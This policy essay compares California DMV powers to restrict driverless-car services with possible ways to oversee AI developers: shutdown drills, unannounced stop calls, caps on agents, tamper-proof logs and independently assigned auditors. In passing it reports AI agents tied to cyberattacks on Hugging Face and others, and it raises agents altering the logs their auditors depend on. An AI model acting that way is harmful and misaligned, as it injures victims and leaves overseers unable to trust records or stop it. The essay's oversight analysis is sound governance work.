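Before 2026, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but could not formally restrict it. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire truck, the department wanted a milder measure, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The collision with the pedestrian happened less than two months later.

By June 2026, the department had acted against only two manufacturers since it began authorizing driverless cars. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. A software check had switched the automated system off because of a harmless rounding difference, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds, too quickly for any remote employee to prevent it.

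Regulators who can only close a service tend to tolerate problems that don't seem to justify closing it, such as a slow emergency line. The 2026 rules therefore let the California DMV impose narrower limits. According to the DMV's announcement, these can cover fleet size, location, speed and weather.

| Measure | How it could help when remote staff can't keep up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cars in an area | Reduces requests directly | The remaining cars may still ask for help all at once |
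| No service in some areas or on some roads | Avoids places where cars often need help | Moves traffic and perhaps problems elsewhere |
| Shorter hours | Confines service to well-staffed shifts | An emergency can occur at any hour |
| Lower speed | Leaves more time to react | A slow car can obstruct traffic |
| No service in bad weather | Avoids some surges in requests | Depends on the forecast |
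| A person in the car | Provides help on the spot | Removes most of the savings from driverless service |
| Suspension or revocation | Ends the need for remote help | Also removes a service that may work well on most days |

A fleet limit best suits a staffing problem, because the department could tie the cap to what the staff had handled in a drill. The company would then have a clear reason to hire people or improve its software.

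In November 2026, the California DMV limited Waymo by road type, barring it from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state once that year because of safety problems. Waymo can keep serving city streets while it works on the problem, so the department could act without closing the whole service.

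The DMV can impose a restriction immediately only if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood that a severe injury will occur or get worse before the department can finish investigating. A driverless car that delays an ambulance could meet this test, but a slow answer on an empty street probably wouldn't. The company can then request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

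To get a restriction lifted, a company must submit data describing how it fixed the problem, and the data must satisfy the department. If the problem was slow remote help, a new staffing chart would be weak evidence, and the department should want to see a surge drill before it lifts the restriction.

### What regulators did after the power cut

California's utilities commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, questioned Waymo at a public conference on January 9, 2026. Waymo would not say at the conference how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company later gave the commission a detailed count in a written filing. A formal demand for figures was therefore more useful to the public than the conference.

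The DMV does not seem to have penalized Waymo over the blackout, since the legislature's June count of DMV actions includes only those against Cruise and Pony.ai. The blackout did not prompt the DMV's new rules, which took effect four months later. The department had published the first draft in August 2024, and the requirement for an emergency telephone line came from a law passed that year.

Those rules would give the department more options next time. It could demand the request logs, then limit the fleet in the affected part of the city until the company showed it could handle a similar surge. But the department would still have to spot the staffing problem in records that the regular reports do not include.

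### Which tools would suit AI developers

An AI developer could report the results of its shutdown drills much as a car company reports stuck cars. The useful figures would be how long it took to reach someone with authority, how long each platform took to stop the model, and how often something kept running. If reports only counted drills, developers would have an incentive to run easy ones.

Developers' staff presumably suspend accounts and stop faulty agents quite often, and developers could also measure how long each case took from the warning to the end of the activity. A regulator could ask for the slowest cases as well as the average time. This would reveal little about a full shutdown, but it would test the monitoring and the staff under real conditions.

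Regulators could easily adapt unannounced calls to AI, as long as officials could prove who they were. An official would call the person on duty and ask them to stop a test copy of a model.

Incident reports are less dependable for AI systems because the developer may not know about an incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems more than a week before OpenAI traced it to its own models, so a regulator also needs reports from victims and cloud companies. California's November proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Lost Coast Outpost. That could help when an engineer knows that a shutdown procedure is broken but the company has reported it as ready.

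The nearest equivalent to a smaller fleet would be a cap on how many AI agents a developer may run, or a ban on connecting them to outside systems. A developer that failed a shutdown drill could keep its chatbot online but lose permission to run agents until it passed. This would require new legislation, because the developer has no permit that an agency could restrict.

Governments without such powers can sue after harm occurs. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can compensate victims and discourage carelessness, but it is too slow a way for governments to find a broken off switch before someone needs it.

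### Before an emergency or after an order

The AI Kill Switch Act would require an audit only after the government had ordered a shutdown. Such an audit has the advantage of examining a real event rather than a rehearsal. But a developer might go years without receiving an order, and its first failure could cause damage before any audit had taken place.

A simple calculation shows how much regular drills could help. Suppose software changes break a shutdown procedure without anyone noticing an average of λ times a year, and the developer tests it every T years. A fault that appears at a random moment lasts about T/2 years until the next drill, so the share of time during which the procedure is broken is roughly:

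$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If the procedure breaks once every two years on average, λ is 0.5. With a drill every three months, it is broken about 6% of the time, and with monthly drills about 2%. If nobody tests it for two years, there is a 63% chance that it is broken by then. The breakage rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that each drill finds every fault and that the developer fixes it at once. A drill that stops only a spare copy of the model would find fewer faults.

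Drills and audits work best together. If a developer's drills took four minutes but a real shutdown took 40, the auditor could look for the cause, and the developer could add it to the next drill. The auditor would need complete logs, preferably stored where neither the developer's staff nor its AI agents could change them. Otherwise the auditor might have to rely on the developer's selective account, as the DMV did in its first review of the Cruise collision.

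### Who chooses the auditor

Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reports that California passed a law in 2026 creating a framework for independent verification organizations, which can test frontier models before release. A California Assembly analysis of a bill on AI auditors describes a commission that would set standards for auditors' work, with procedures for suspending or ending their registration.

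California's November proposals to license auditors, and perhaps to assign their work, would go further. Licensing would mainly deal with the worst auditors, because an agency will rarely revoke a license over one generous judgment. Assigning the work would also reduce the everyday pressure to be lenient, since a company couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

Good evidence for this comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there. For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The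 experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much assignment alone achieved. California would be wise to copy the rechecks too.

Assigning auditors to developers works less well if only a few organizations are qualified. With three, a developer would soon deal with all of them, and the state would hesitate to revoke the license of an auditor it couldn't easily replace. Individual auditors may also be tempted to go easy on an AI company they hope to work for. A waiting period before they could join a company they had audited would reduce that temptation, though it might put off skilled applicants.

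The DMV has a simpler option, which is to consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case. Experts working for the department don't depend on the company's goodwill for future work, but they need access to the company's records.
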